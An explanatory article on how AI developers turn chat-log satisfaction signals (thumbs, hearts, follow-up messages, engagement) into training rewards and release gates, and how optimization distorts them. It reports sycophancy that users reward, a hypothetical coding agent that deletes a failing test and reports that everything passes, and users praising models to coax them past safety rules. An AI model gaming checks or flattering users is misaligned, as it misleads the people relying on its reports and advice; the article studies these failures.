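# User satisfaction signals from chat logs as optimization targets, and how optimization corrupts them

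## What satisfaction signals are and how they feed back into a model

Satisfaction signals are records in an AI assistant's chat logs that its developer takes as signs that a user was pleased or displeased. Examples include a thumbs-up under an answer, a "thanks, that fixed it" in the next message, or the same person's return the following morning. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta collect these signals from ordinary use, train new versions of their models on them, and consult them when deciding which version to release. Both uses tend to move the model toward behavior that produces more positive signals, which may or may not be behavior that serves the user.

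### Explicit, implicit and inferred signals

Explicit feedback is a signal that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers shown side by side. In Meta AI, a user can press and hold on a message and pick a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. According to Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, about one message in a thousand gets one. The other 999 leave Meta with little to go on, since a missing heart may mean displeasure, indifference, or a user who never found the gesture. (Han and colleagues themselves file the heart under "implicit" signals, but a user who picks one does so deliberately.)

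Implicit signals come from behavior that the user did not intend as a rating, such as deleting a model's code five minutes after the model wrote it. Composer, a coding model from the code editor company Cursor, edits a programmer's files on request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues track whether Composer's edits stay in the codebase and whether the programmer's next message expresses dissatisfaction.

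Return visits are another implicit signal. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it watches whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. So it is not always obvious whether a higher value of a behavioral signal means a more satisfied user. An hour-long session may mean that the user was absorbed or that they were stuck.

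The user's next message is the richest of these traces, but it is surprisingly hard to interpret. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled by hand each user message after the first in 109 real conversations. They marked each one as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for something the answer had left out. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback. Praise was rare. Human annotators mostly agreed on the labels, but GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, got about 55 percent right when it sorted the same messages into positive, negative and neither.

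Most conversations have no thumb or heart, so developers also build satisfaction classifiers, which are models that estimate from a conversation how likely the user was to be satisfied or to react positively. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft method for doing this. GPT-4 first reads conversations that users had marked with a thumb and lists up to three ways in which each user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condenses these lists into a short rubric and applies the rubric to conversations that have no thumb. Such a rubric treats repeated rephrasing of the same question as a sign of dissatisfaction and curious follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction.

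OpenAI researchers have also used a classifier of this sort. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted ChatGPT messages by purpose. According to a passage from the paper quoted in National Review, messages asking for information or advice scored better both on a satisfaction classifier and in direct user feedback. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns averages over a very broad category of use, and a classifier can get those averages right while misjudging many individual conversations.

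Comparing inferred satisfaction with users' own ratings shows how inaccurate it can be. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,474 assistant answers from Chinese-language conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill, which 90 users had rated from 1 to 5. Language models with generic grading instructions produced scores that correlated with those ratings at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. An evaluator that also used each user's earlier ratings and preferences reached 0.36. That evaluator uses the conversation up to the answer but not the user's reply, so a classifier that reads the reply has more information. Still, inferred satisfaction is an estimate, and often a rough one. Averaging over many conversations removes random errors but not a consistent bias, such as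 one toward cheerful answers, which training can pick up.

### How a signal changes the model

A language model does not store one fixed answer to each question. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and draws its response from them, so the same prompt can produce a blunt answer now and a flattering one a minute later. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities. The loop, as described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is short:

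1. The model receives a prompt and writes responses to it.
2. A scoring procedure rates each response. The rating is the reward.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

Training repeats this over a very large number of prompts. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing responses. Suppose someone asks whether their plan for a café is sound. In ten attempts, the policy praises the plan four times and points out six times that it leaves out rent. If praise gets the higher score, the policy will praise such plans a little more often after the update, and nearly always after enough updates. The update uses only the score, so it is the same whether praise scored higher because the plan was good or because people enjoy hearing that it is.

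In practice the reward combines several criteria. OpenAI says its reward depends on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules for model behavior, and liked by users. The relative weights of these criteria shape the resulting model. Because users can't rate the millions of responses a model produces in training, their reactions usually enter through a reward model, a second model whose score serves as the reward. A developer can use a satisfaction classifier as the reward model. Meta's, for example, estimates the probability that a response will receive a heart.

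A signal can also influence a model without being used to train it. Before a full release, companies run A/B tests, in which they randomly give different versions to different users and compare the logged behavior. OpenAI's small-scale tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. If a version must reach a certain result before it ships, the measurement is a release gate. Han and colleagues recommend their heart classifier for both training and release gating. As a gate, it scores a candidate's responses to a fixed set of prompts, and the company can hold back any candidate whose average score falls. They add that the gate also needs separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because the classifier mainly captures positive tone.

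The two routes are often used together. In the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, thumbs data was part of the reward, and favorable test results contributed to the decision to launch. But a company can use one route without the other, which matters to anyone trying to find out what shaped a model. It could truthfully say that it never trains on thumbs data while still using that data to choose which model its users get.

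### Choosing the best version is also optimization

An A/B test is both a check on quality and a weak form of optimization. The optimization is easy to miss because nobody updates the model during the test.

If a team builds ten versions of an assistant whose thumbs-up rates follow a bell curve, and ships the one with the highest rate, that version will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for such versions. With only two to choose from, it will be a little under 0.6 above. If flattery raises the rate, the winning version will tend to be more flattering than the typical candidate, even though no engineer asked for flattery and no reward function included it.

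Selection and training are more closely linked than this example suggests. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimized responses against the smaller models. The gains followed the pattern expected from using noisy comparisons to pick a high value from a series of random draws, which explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The experiment was synthetic and involved no users, so it supports the analogy but does not measure any company's A/B tests.

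What makes selection weaker is how far it can travel. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. They measured the distance from the starting policy by KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they come apart. For best-of-n the distance is

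KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so the best of 10 responses sits at about 1.4, and the best of 1,000 at only 5.9. Selection stays near what the model would have written anyway. In reinforcement learning each step starts from where the previous one ended, and Gao and colleagues found the distance growing roughly with the square of the number of steps when nothing held it back. They also caution against reading KL divergence as a universal gauge of optimization, since reinforcement learning covers more distance for the same gain. Both methods can nevertheless push too far: the score that was the target keeps rising while the quality it stood for falls.

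Picking the highest-scoring of ten finished versions of a model uses the same arithmetic as picking the highest-scoring response. One round has a mild effect, but companies run many rounds, and each new candidate is usually built from an earlier winner, so small preferences for the same trait can add up. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch, and each combined many smaller adjustments that the company had tested independently.

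### Reaction, satisfaction, later judgment and benefit

Discussions of user feedback often slide between four different things.

| | What it is | How a company could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Logged reaction | The mark in the record: a thumb, a heart, a message of thanks, a kept edit | Read the log |
| Momentary satisfaction | How pleased the user is with the answer on reading it | Ask at once |
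| Later judgment | What the user thinks of the answer after living with its results | Ask weeks or months later |
| Benefit | Whether the answer left the user better off than a good alternative would have | Check the answer and its consequences |

Suppose a freelance illustrator asks an assistant whether she can deduct her home studio from her taxable income. The rules where she lives allow it, but the assistant tells her, warmly and clearly, that she can't. She writes "Perfect, thank you so much!" and taps the thumbs-up. The logged reaction is positive, and she is satisfied at that moment because her question seems settled. Then she overpays her tax. If an accountant spots the mistake the next spring, she will judge the answer very differently, but the thumbs-up will still be in the log and perhaps already in a training set. If nobody ever spots it, she will still think well of the answer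 even though she overpaid.

A classifier trained on such logs is unlikely to catch the error, because the logs contain no sign of it. Consistent with this, Han and colleagues found that their heart classifier, trained on a million examples, was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

The first two items in the table can also differ. Meta's users often give a heart to close a conversation on a friendly note, so the heart is partly a goodbye. Some users in the conversations that Liu and colleagues examined were trying to talk a model out of its safety rules and praised it to encourage it to go on. Conversely, a user may dislike a correct and useful answer because it says that a deadline has passed or that a symptom needs a doctor, and leave without a word or with a thumbs-down.

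Developers know about at least part of this. Han and colleagues write that they do not claim to optimize users' true satisfaction, and that hearts are a practical proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quantity that matters. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether the user liked the answer in the moment. That is a move from the second row of the table toward the third and fourth. Measurements further down the table are slower and more expensive, which is a large part of why the first row is used so much.

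### When the measure becomes the target

The first row is good enough for many purposes. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that only wants to find broken answers can learn a lot from thumbs. Gao and colleagues word Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and this becomes a problem when a company uses the same record as a reward or a release gate.

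Users thank an assistant for many reasons. In the logs of an ordinary model, the most common may well be that the answer helped, but this link between thanks and benefit depends on the kind of answers the model gave. Optimizing for thanks changes those answers, because it favors anything that raises the score. If warmth or agreement raises the score more easily than accuracy does, the new model will produce more of both, and thanks in its logs will be weaker evidence that an answer helped.

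But Goodhart's law is an adage and can't be used to predict how quickly optimization will corrupt a measure. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, true quality at first rose with the proxy and only later declined, so some optimization against an imperfect measure can help. For assistants that learn from their users, the empirical question is whether satisfaction signals still measure satisfaction after developers have used them to train or select a model, and whether satisfied users still tend to benefit.

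## How clicks and inferred satisfaction are turned into a training reward

Developers use several procedures to turn users' reactions to old responses into scores for new ones. Each procedure relies on an assumption about what a reaction means, and if the assumption is wrong, the error becomes part of the reward.

### Predicting a yes/no reaction

The simplest procedure trains a classifier on single responses. Each training example contains a conversation, the assistant's response, and a label y, which is 1 if the user reacted (with a heart, say) and 0 if not. The classifier outputs a number p between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it to lower the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all examples:

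loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a response that got a heart, only the first term counts. The loss is then about 0.1 if the classifier predicted p = 0.9 and 2.3 if it predicted p = 0.1. For a response without a heart, only the second term counts, and the loss rises with p. The average loss is lowest when p matches how often users give a heart to responses of that kind, so developers can read p as a probability.

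With rare reactions, though, a classifier can get a low loss by giving nearly every response a score close to zero. Developers therefore often show it more positive examples than the logs contain. At Meta, Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts from 0.1 percent of messages to 10 percent of the training data. This inflates the output, and the correction is easiest in odds. In real traffic the odds of a heart are 1 to 999, and in the training data they are 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. So

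true odds = output odds ÷ 111

An output of 0.5 means odds of 1, hence true odds of 1/111, or a true rate of about 0.9 percent. An output of 0.9 corresponds to about 7.5 percent, and an output of 0.1 to the ordinary 0.1 percent. (The calculation assumes that the developer drew both the hearts and the non-hearts at random from the same traffic.)

The correction never changes which of two responses scores higher, so a developer who only wants the best of four responses can skip it. But it does change the distances between scores, which matter when the developer adds this score to other scores. The steps from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.9 are equal before correction, but afterward the second is about eight times as large as the first.

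A harder problem is that a user can like an answer without clicking anything. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copied answer as evidence that the user both liked the answer and acted on it. Suppose 90 percent of users like a certain coding answer, but only one in 2,000 of them taps a heart, while 60 percent like a certain piece of banter and one in 100 of them taps. The banter will collect hearts about thirteen times as often. A classifier trained on these logs will score the banter far higher, which is correct as a prediction of hearts even though more users like the coding answer.

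Han and colleagues found that real users' heart reactions clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Comparing only responses to the same prompt removes part of the resulting distortion, but some responses, such as a warm goodbye, also invite a heart more than others.

### Choices between two answers

Side-by-side choices avoid much of this, because the user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The usual way to turn such picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

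P(user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that leads by 1 point wins about 73 percent of the time, and one that leads by 2 points wins about 88 percent. To train a reward model, the developer feeds in a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, and adjusts the model to lower −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the model's score. The trained model can then score a single new answer.

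The reward model's scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a developer can't tell from a score of 3 whether a user would be pleased, only that the answer would usually beat one with a score of 2. When both answers are bad, the user's pick still makes one the winner, and training still pushes toward it.

The developer then trains the policy to earn a high average score without moving too far from where it started. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write it out, the policy maximizes

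average reward − β × KL(trained policy, starting policy)

where β sets how much each unit of distance costs. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Let m(y) be the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained policy makes answer y than the starting policy did. The DPO loss is

−log σ(β m(A) − β m(B))

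for a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B. Lowering it makes A likelier relative to B.

This formula also shows why ordinary preference training needs pairs of answers. For a policy trained to the optimum, β m(y) equals the reward of y minus an amount that depends only on the prompt and is hard to compute. Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so this amount cancels when one answer's β m(y) is subtracted from the other's. A single thumbs-up comes with no second answer to subtract. Pairing it with another user's thumbs-down on an answer to a different prompt doesn't work, because the unknown amounts differ between the two prompts.

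### Learning from unpaired thumbs

Most thumbs in a log are of this single kind. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues propose, uses them directly. It takes a prompt, one answer and a label of good or bad, and it outputs an adjusted policy. In place of the missing second answer it uses a reference point z₀, the KL divergence between the trained and the starting policy. The value of an example is

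v = λ⁺ σ(β(m(y) − z₀)) for a thumbs-up

v = λ⁻ σ(β(z₀ − m(y))) for a thumbs-down

and the loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ⁺ or λ⁻ to match the label. The two weights set how much each kind of thumb counts.

For a liked answer with λ⁺ = 1 and the default β of 0.1, m and z₀ are both 0 before training, and the loss is 0.5. If training raises m to 10, the answer becomes about 22,000 times likelier, but over 250 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes) that is only about 4 percent per token. If z₀ has risen to 2, the loss drops to 0.31. If the policy has changed so indiscriminately that z₀ is also 10, the loss is back at 0.5. The policy can therefore lower the loss only by favoring liked answers more than it has shifted overall.

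KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. A developer can set KTO's separate weights for good and bad examples to reproduce this aversion to losses, or to compensate when one kind of example outnumbers the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise keeping the total weight of the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. If there is one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, each thumbs-up should therefore count 10 to 15 times as much as each thumbs-down.

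On school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5 percent, against 40.0 percent for the same model trained with DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO still beat its DPO counterpart when the researchers discarded up to 90 percent of the good examples, leaving most bad answers without a partner. But the labels came from existing preference datasets, which the researchers split into good and bad halves. The tests therefore show that pairs are unnecessary, but not how well KTO would work with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product.

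The method also gives almost no weight to examples on the flat ends of the σ curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as partial protection against mislabeled feedback, at the risk of ignoring hard but correct examples. It protects much less against a consistent bias, such as users' habit of giving a thumbs-up to confident wrong answers.

### Scoring the user's next message

Most users never press a feedback button, but many write another message. Researchers were trying to use these messages as a reward before ChatGPT existed. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 small chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user input and chatbot reply. They computed rewards from what users wrote back. One reward measured sentiment, using a model trained on tweets to predict which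 emojis would suit the user's message. Others counted the words the user typed, the turns in the conversation, and each "ha", as a sign of laughter.

Jaques and colleagues then trained a separate chatbot on each reward and paid people to talk to them. The chatbot trained on sentiment got the highest total across five ratings, 15.4 out of 35, while the one trained on users' up and down votes got 13.0. The margins of error overlap, so these scores are fairly weak evidence for the ranking. Jaques and colleagues conclude that implicit signals scale better than buttons, which few people press.

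In the same study, the combined reward used signals from users but also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions. Versions trained without a KL penalty asked a question every turn and filled each message to the maximum length, often with nonsense. Versions trained with the penalty stayed readable and became more polite and cheerful. Compared with the original chatbot, the trained versions drew better reactions from users by the measures in the reward, but their quality ratings were no higher.

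Later work used language models to interpret the user's reply. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to mark messages that expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 148,715 public conversations with ChatGPT, following a rubric adapted from Lin and colleagues. GPT-4's agreement with human annotators was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. About 13 percent of the conversations contained such a signal, and complaints were far more common than praise.

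The next step turned the complaints into preference pairs. The answer that had drawn the complaint became the rejected one. GPT-4 summarized what the user seemed to want and wrote a new answer to fit, which became the preferred one. It was also told to keep the answer safe. In another version, the model being trained wrote both answers. The process produced 20,281 examples for preference training. The user never saw the preferred answer, so it is a language model's guess about what would have satisfied them.

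Most of the improvement from training on WildFeedback seems to come from its good answers rather than from the user feedback. The small model Phi 3 rose from 24.3 to 34.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, but training on a standard dataset with no user feedback raised it to 32.5 percent. With a different model, Qwen 2, the standard dataset did slightly better than the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback. Liu and colleagues found that using what users' follow-ups said, in addition to whether they were positive, helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

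A newer method does without a satisfaction label altogether. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the model compare itself with what it would have written had it known the user's reply. For each token in the original answer they compute

log [P(token | conversation, user's reply) / P(token | conversation)]

Training makes a token more likely if its value is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet," and objects that they wanted only one word. With the objection in its context, the model gives the extra words a low probability, so training penalizes those words specifically, whereas a thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer.

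Training four small models on 14,000 of the conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected raised most scores a little. One 8-billion-parameter model went from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 on an instruction-following test. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard technical prompts.

The method optimizes a reward without using a reward model. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, optimizing this reward amounts to maximizing the hidden preferences of the user who replied. The reward also depends on how the model interprets the reply. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, and the model tends to give in to such objections, the reward would presumably penalize the correct answer.

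These conversations were all old logs, and the answers in them came from other models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on users' written feedback and their long-term chat history. It also uses fixed data, but predicts major gains from letting a deployed model keep learning from its own users. Cursor already trains its coding model this way.

### Engagement as the reward

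A company can also reward a response for what the user does next in the app: carry on, ask for another version, or come back tomorrow. Chai Research, whose app offers chats with fictional characters, friends and mentors, tried several such rewards on its users. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how it worked:

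1. From logged conversations, the company built a dataset of 50 million partial chats, each ending in a chatbot reply.
2. It labeled replies automatically. Under one scheme a reply was good if the user kept talking afterwards. Under another it was good if the user did not press the button for a new version.
3. It trained a small reward model to predict the label.
4. In the live app, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the user saw the one with the highest score.

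The chatbot's weights never changed. Best-of-four selection allows a KL divergence of only about 0.6 per reply, by the formula in the previous section, but it had a considerable effect on users. In a 30-day A/B test, Chai assigned groups of new users to chatbots with different reward models and compared them with a group whose chatbot had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
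|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Microsoft's chatbot Zo. Among Zo's heaviest users, those with very long sessions had fewer of them, and vice versa. This is only a correlation, but it fits Chai's experiment, and "engagement" evidently isn't a single quantity that a company can increase.

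Irvine and colleagues claim in their abstract that conversations on Chai became up to 70 percent longer, but the largest gain in their results is about 54 percent, and that includes a switch to a different chatbot. The text also still has placeholders where numbers should be. The measures respond to things other than reply quality, since adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3 percent. Irvine and colleagues treat engagement as the goal because they think social chatbots are meant to entertain, and they did not test whether the people who stayed longer were better off.

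Labels based on conversation length also require deciding which replies get credit. Chai counted the last reply before the user left as a failure. Jaques and colleagues spread a reward for the whole conversation over its replies and gave the most to those near the end. The same final reply can therefore be penalized under Chai's method and rewarded under the other. Different signals can also conflict, since a pleasant farewell tends to be rewarded under Meta's hearts and penalized under Chai's labels.

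### Combining rewards

The usual way to combine several rewards is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Because training responds to the total reward, changing one weight changes how much the others matter. Suppose answer A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for expected hearts, and answer B scores 0.7 and 0.6. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on hearts, A wins by 0.58 to 0.55. If the weight on hearts rises to 0.3, B wins by 0.67 to 0.62. The more helpful answer now loses, even though the weight on helpfulness hasn't changed. Adding a reward can also change the strength of the KL penalty relative to the total reward. If every weight doubles while β stays the same, the policy has the same incentive to move away from its starting point as if β had been cut in half.

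The weights alone do not show which reward dominates, because the scores may have different ranges. Jaques and colleagues combined seven rewards with similar weights, between about 0.12 and 0.16, but one reward was the number of words in the user's reply and another gave at most 1 point for asking a question. If raw counts go into the sum, a 20-word reply contributes nearly 3 points and a question at most 0.16. The same problem arises with a heart classifier, because correcting for upsampling shrinks most of its scores to a few thousandths or less. A weight of 0.3 therefore usually has much less effect on the corrected score than on the uncorrected one.

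In three otherwise identical training runs at Meta, Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They treated each objective as a separate task with its own reward model and prompts. Adding hearts reduced helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70 percent to 64 and then 54 percent, and in the last run hearts counted as much as safety. How much this harms the other objectives depends on whether their rewards agree with the reward for hearts. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, while hearts and safety moved in opposite directions, partly because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one.

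## What users' approval rewards besides benefit

Users' reactions are a distorted measure of how well an assistant served them, even before anyone trains a model on those reactions. Few users react, and those who do may not be typical. People also like to hear that they are right, rate answers before seeing the consequences, and overlook errors. Some use their ratings to get something from the model.

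### Few messages get a reaction

*Constraining Participation* (2024) found that 84 percent of the ChatGPT users it surveyed had used the feedback features. That is compatible with Meta's one heart per thousand messages, since someone who sends ten messages a day and reacts to one in a thousand still reacts three or four times a year. But these reactions cover only a small share of messages, and users choose which ones.

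Respondents mostly gave feedback about performance. Fewer raised concerns about harmful, biased or misleading answers, even though OpenAI had asked for feedback on risks and harms. A low number of complaints about misleading answers is therefore weak evidence that such answers are rare.

Anthropic warns that the people who press the thumbs buttons in its assistant Claude may not represent Claude's users as a whole, and that ratings probably overrepresent both very good and very bad conversations. The sample can also change as the model improves. When basic mistakes become rarer, users complain about them less, and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings. Anthropic gives this as one possible reason why troubling conversations made up a growing share of rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025.

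The direction of the bias depends on the signal. A satisfied user has little reason to write again, which may be why Liu and colleagues found many complaints and little praise in follow-up messages. Hearts record only approval. The same users will therefore seem less happy to a company that reads their follow-ups than to one that counts their hearts.

### Users like an assistant that takes their side

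*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel described on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged that the person asking was in the wrong. Each participant read one reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum's users.

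In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behavior as justified or unacceptable. The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
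|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Thumbs ratings and return visits roughly correspond to the first two rows, where the supportive reply does better, but an ordinary chat log contains nothing like the last two. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read the supportive one.

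Agreement mattered much more than warmth. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the replies in a friendly, informal tone, which had no clear effect on rated quality or on participants' wish to return. Meta's heart classifier, by contrast, mainly detects positive tone. The two signals may therefore reward different traits, and a company that makes its model sound less flattering may still have a model that sides with the user too often.

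These experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking support. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants presumably deserved the support they got. The imagined quarrels are better evidence that people reward unjustified agreement, although the participants were only role-playing.

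### Agreement in preference data

Researchers had already found a preference for agreement in the data that companies use to train models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen between two answers. It described each pair by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen. All else equal, people favored the answer that matched the user's beliefs. Together the features predicted 71.3 percent of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did.

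Newer work suggests this effect is smaller and less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the gap differed between datasets. The gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement.

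Preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how closely both kinds of data align with a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy. Preference data aligned more closely than the example answers for only one of three models. So an assistant that flatters its users may not have learned to from their ratings. But training on a signal that favors agreement would still make it more sycophantic.

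### Approval comes before the consequences

Users give most ratings within minutes, but the effects of advice can take weeks to appear. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how users rate conversations with "disempowerment potential," the risk that a conversation leads a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed theories about surveillance and persecution, judged whether a partner was "toxic," or wrote full romantic messages that users then appeared to send.

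Such cases are rare. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and rated about 1 in 1,300 as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, though, about 8 percent had at least moderate potential of some kind. More than 95 percent of the classifier's labels were within one level of a human's. This is a fairly loose standard because the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one.

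Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The pattern held across topics.

The share of thumbs-ups was well below average, however, in conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. Some of this drop comes from the method, because the classifier flagged expressions of regret such as "it wasn't me," and a user who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

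But a company will seldom see this regret, because users have to return to the same conversation and express it. In the December sample, signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in only about 1 in 5,600 conversations, and Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher. If a user sends the message, regrets it and never tells Claude, the log contains only their reaction to the draft.

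Users as a group don't mark disempowering conversations down, so a reward based on thumbs ratings would do little to discourage such conversations and might well encourage them. The higher approval does not prove that users prefer disempowering answers, though. People who ask for a script may simply be pleased to get one. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful one.

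Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering responses, sampled 32 responses to each, and let the reward model choose among them. Giving it more responses to choose from barely changed the share of its choices that were disempowering. The reward model did not favor disempowering responses as strongly as users' raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did little to filter them out. The grader was noisy, which may have hidden a larger effect.

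### Users cannot penalize what they do not notice

Unlike users whose ratings fell, those who appeared to have adopted a false belief because of Claude still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Signs of this appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations in the December sample. Some of these users canceled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

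Asking users again a month later would identify some of those who regretted sending a message, but not those who still believe in the conspiracy, because they, like the illustrator who overpaid her tax, don't know that anything went wrong.

Flattery can be just as hard to notice. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the supportive model as "fair" or "honest." In an earlier version of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the two groups showed no clear difference in how often they called their model objective.

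Errors are even easier to miss when an assistant acts on its own. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. One agent deletes the failing test and reports that everything passes. Another tries for twenty minutes and reports that it couldn't find the bug. The programmer sincerely thanks the first and complains to the second. Experiments with simulated users, described in a later section, show that a model can learn to exploit ratings like these.

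### Some users give feedback to steer the model

A rating need not express an opinion, since some users, as mentioned earlier, praise a model to coax it past its safety rules. To look for this on a larger scale, Liu and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector on user messages from two collections of conversations. They took 1,000 messages that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random from each collection. In both collections, the messages that led to praise scored slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused.

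How much this matters depends on who is using the product. The LMSYS conversations come from a website where people test and compare models. The prompts that led to praise there had the lowest average quality, and many were attempts to get around safety rules. The WildChat conversations come from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. Its praised prompts had the highest quality, perhaps because users were thanking the model for handling a specific and difficult request. A developer who learned from WildChat that praise marks good work would be wrong to assume the same on LMSYS.

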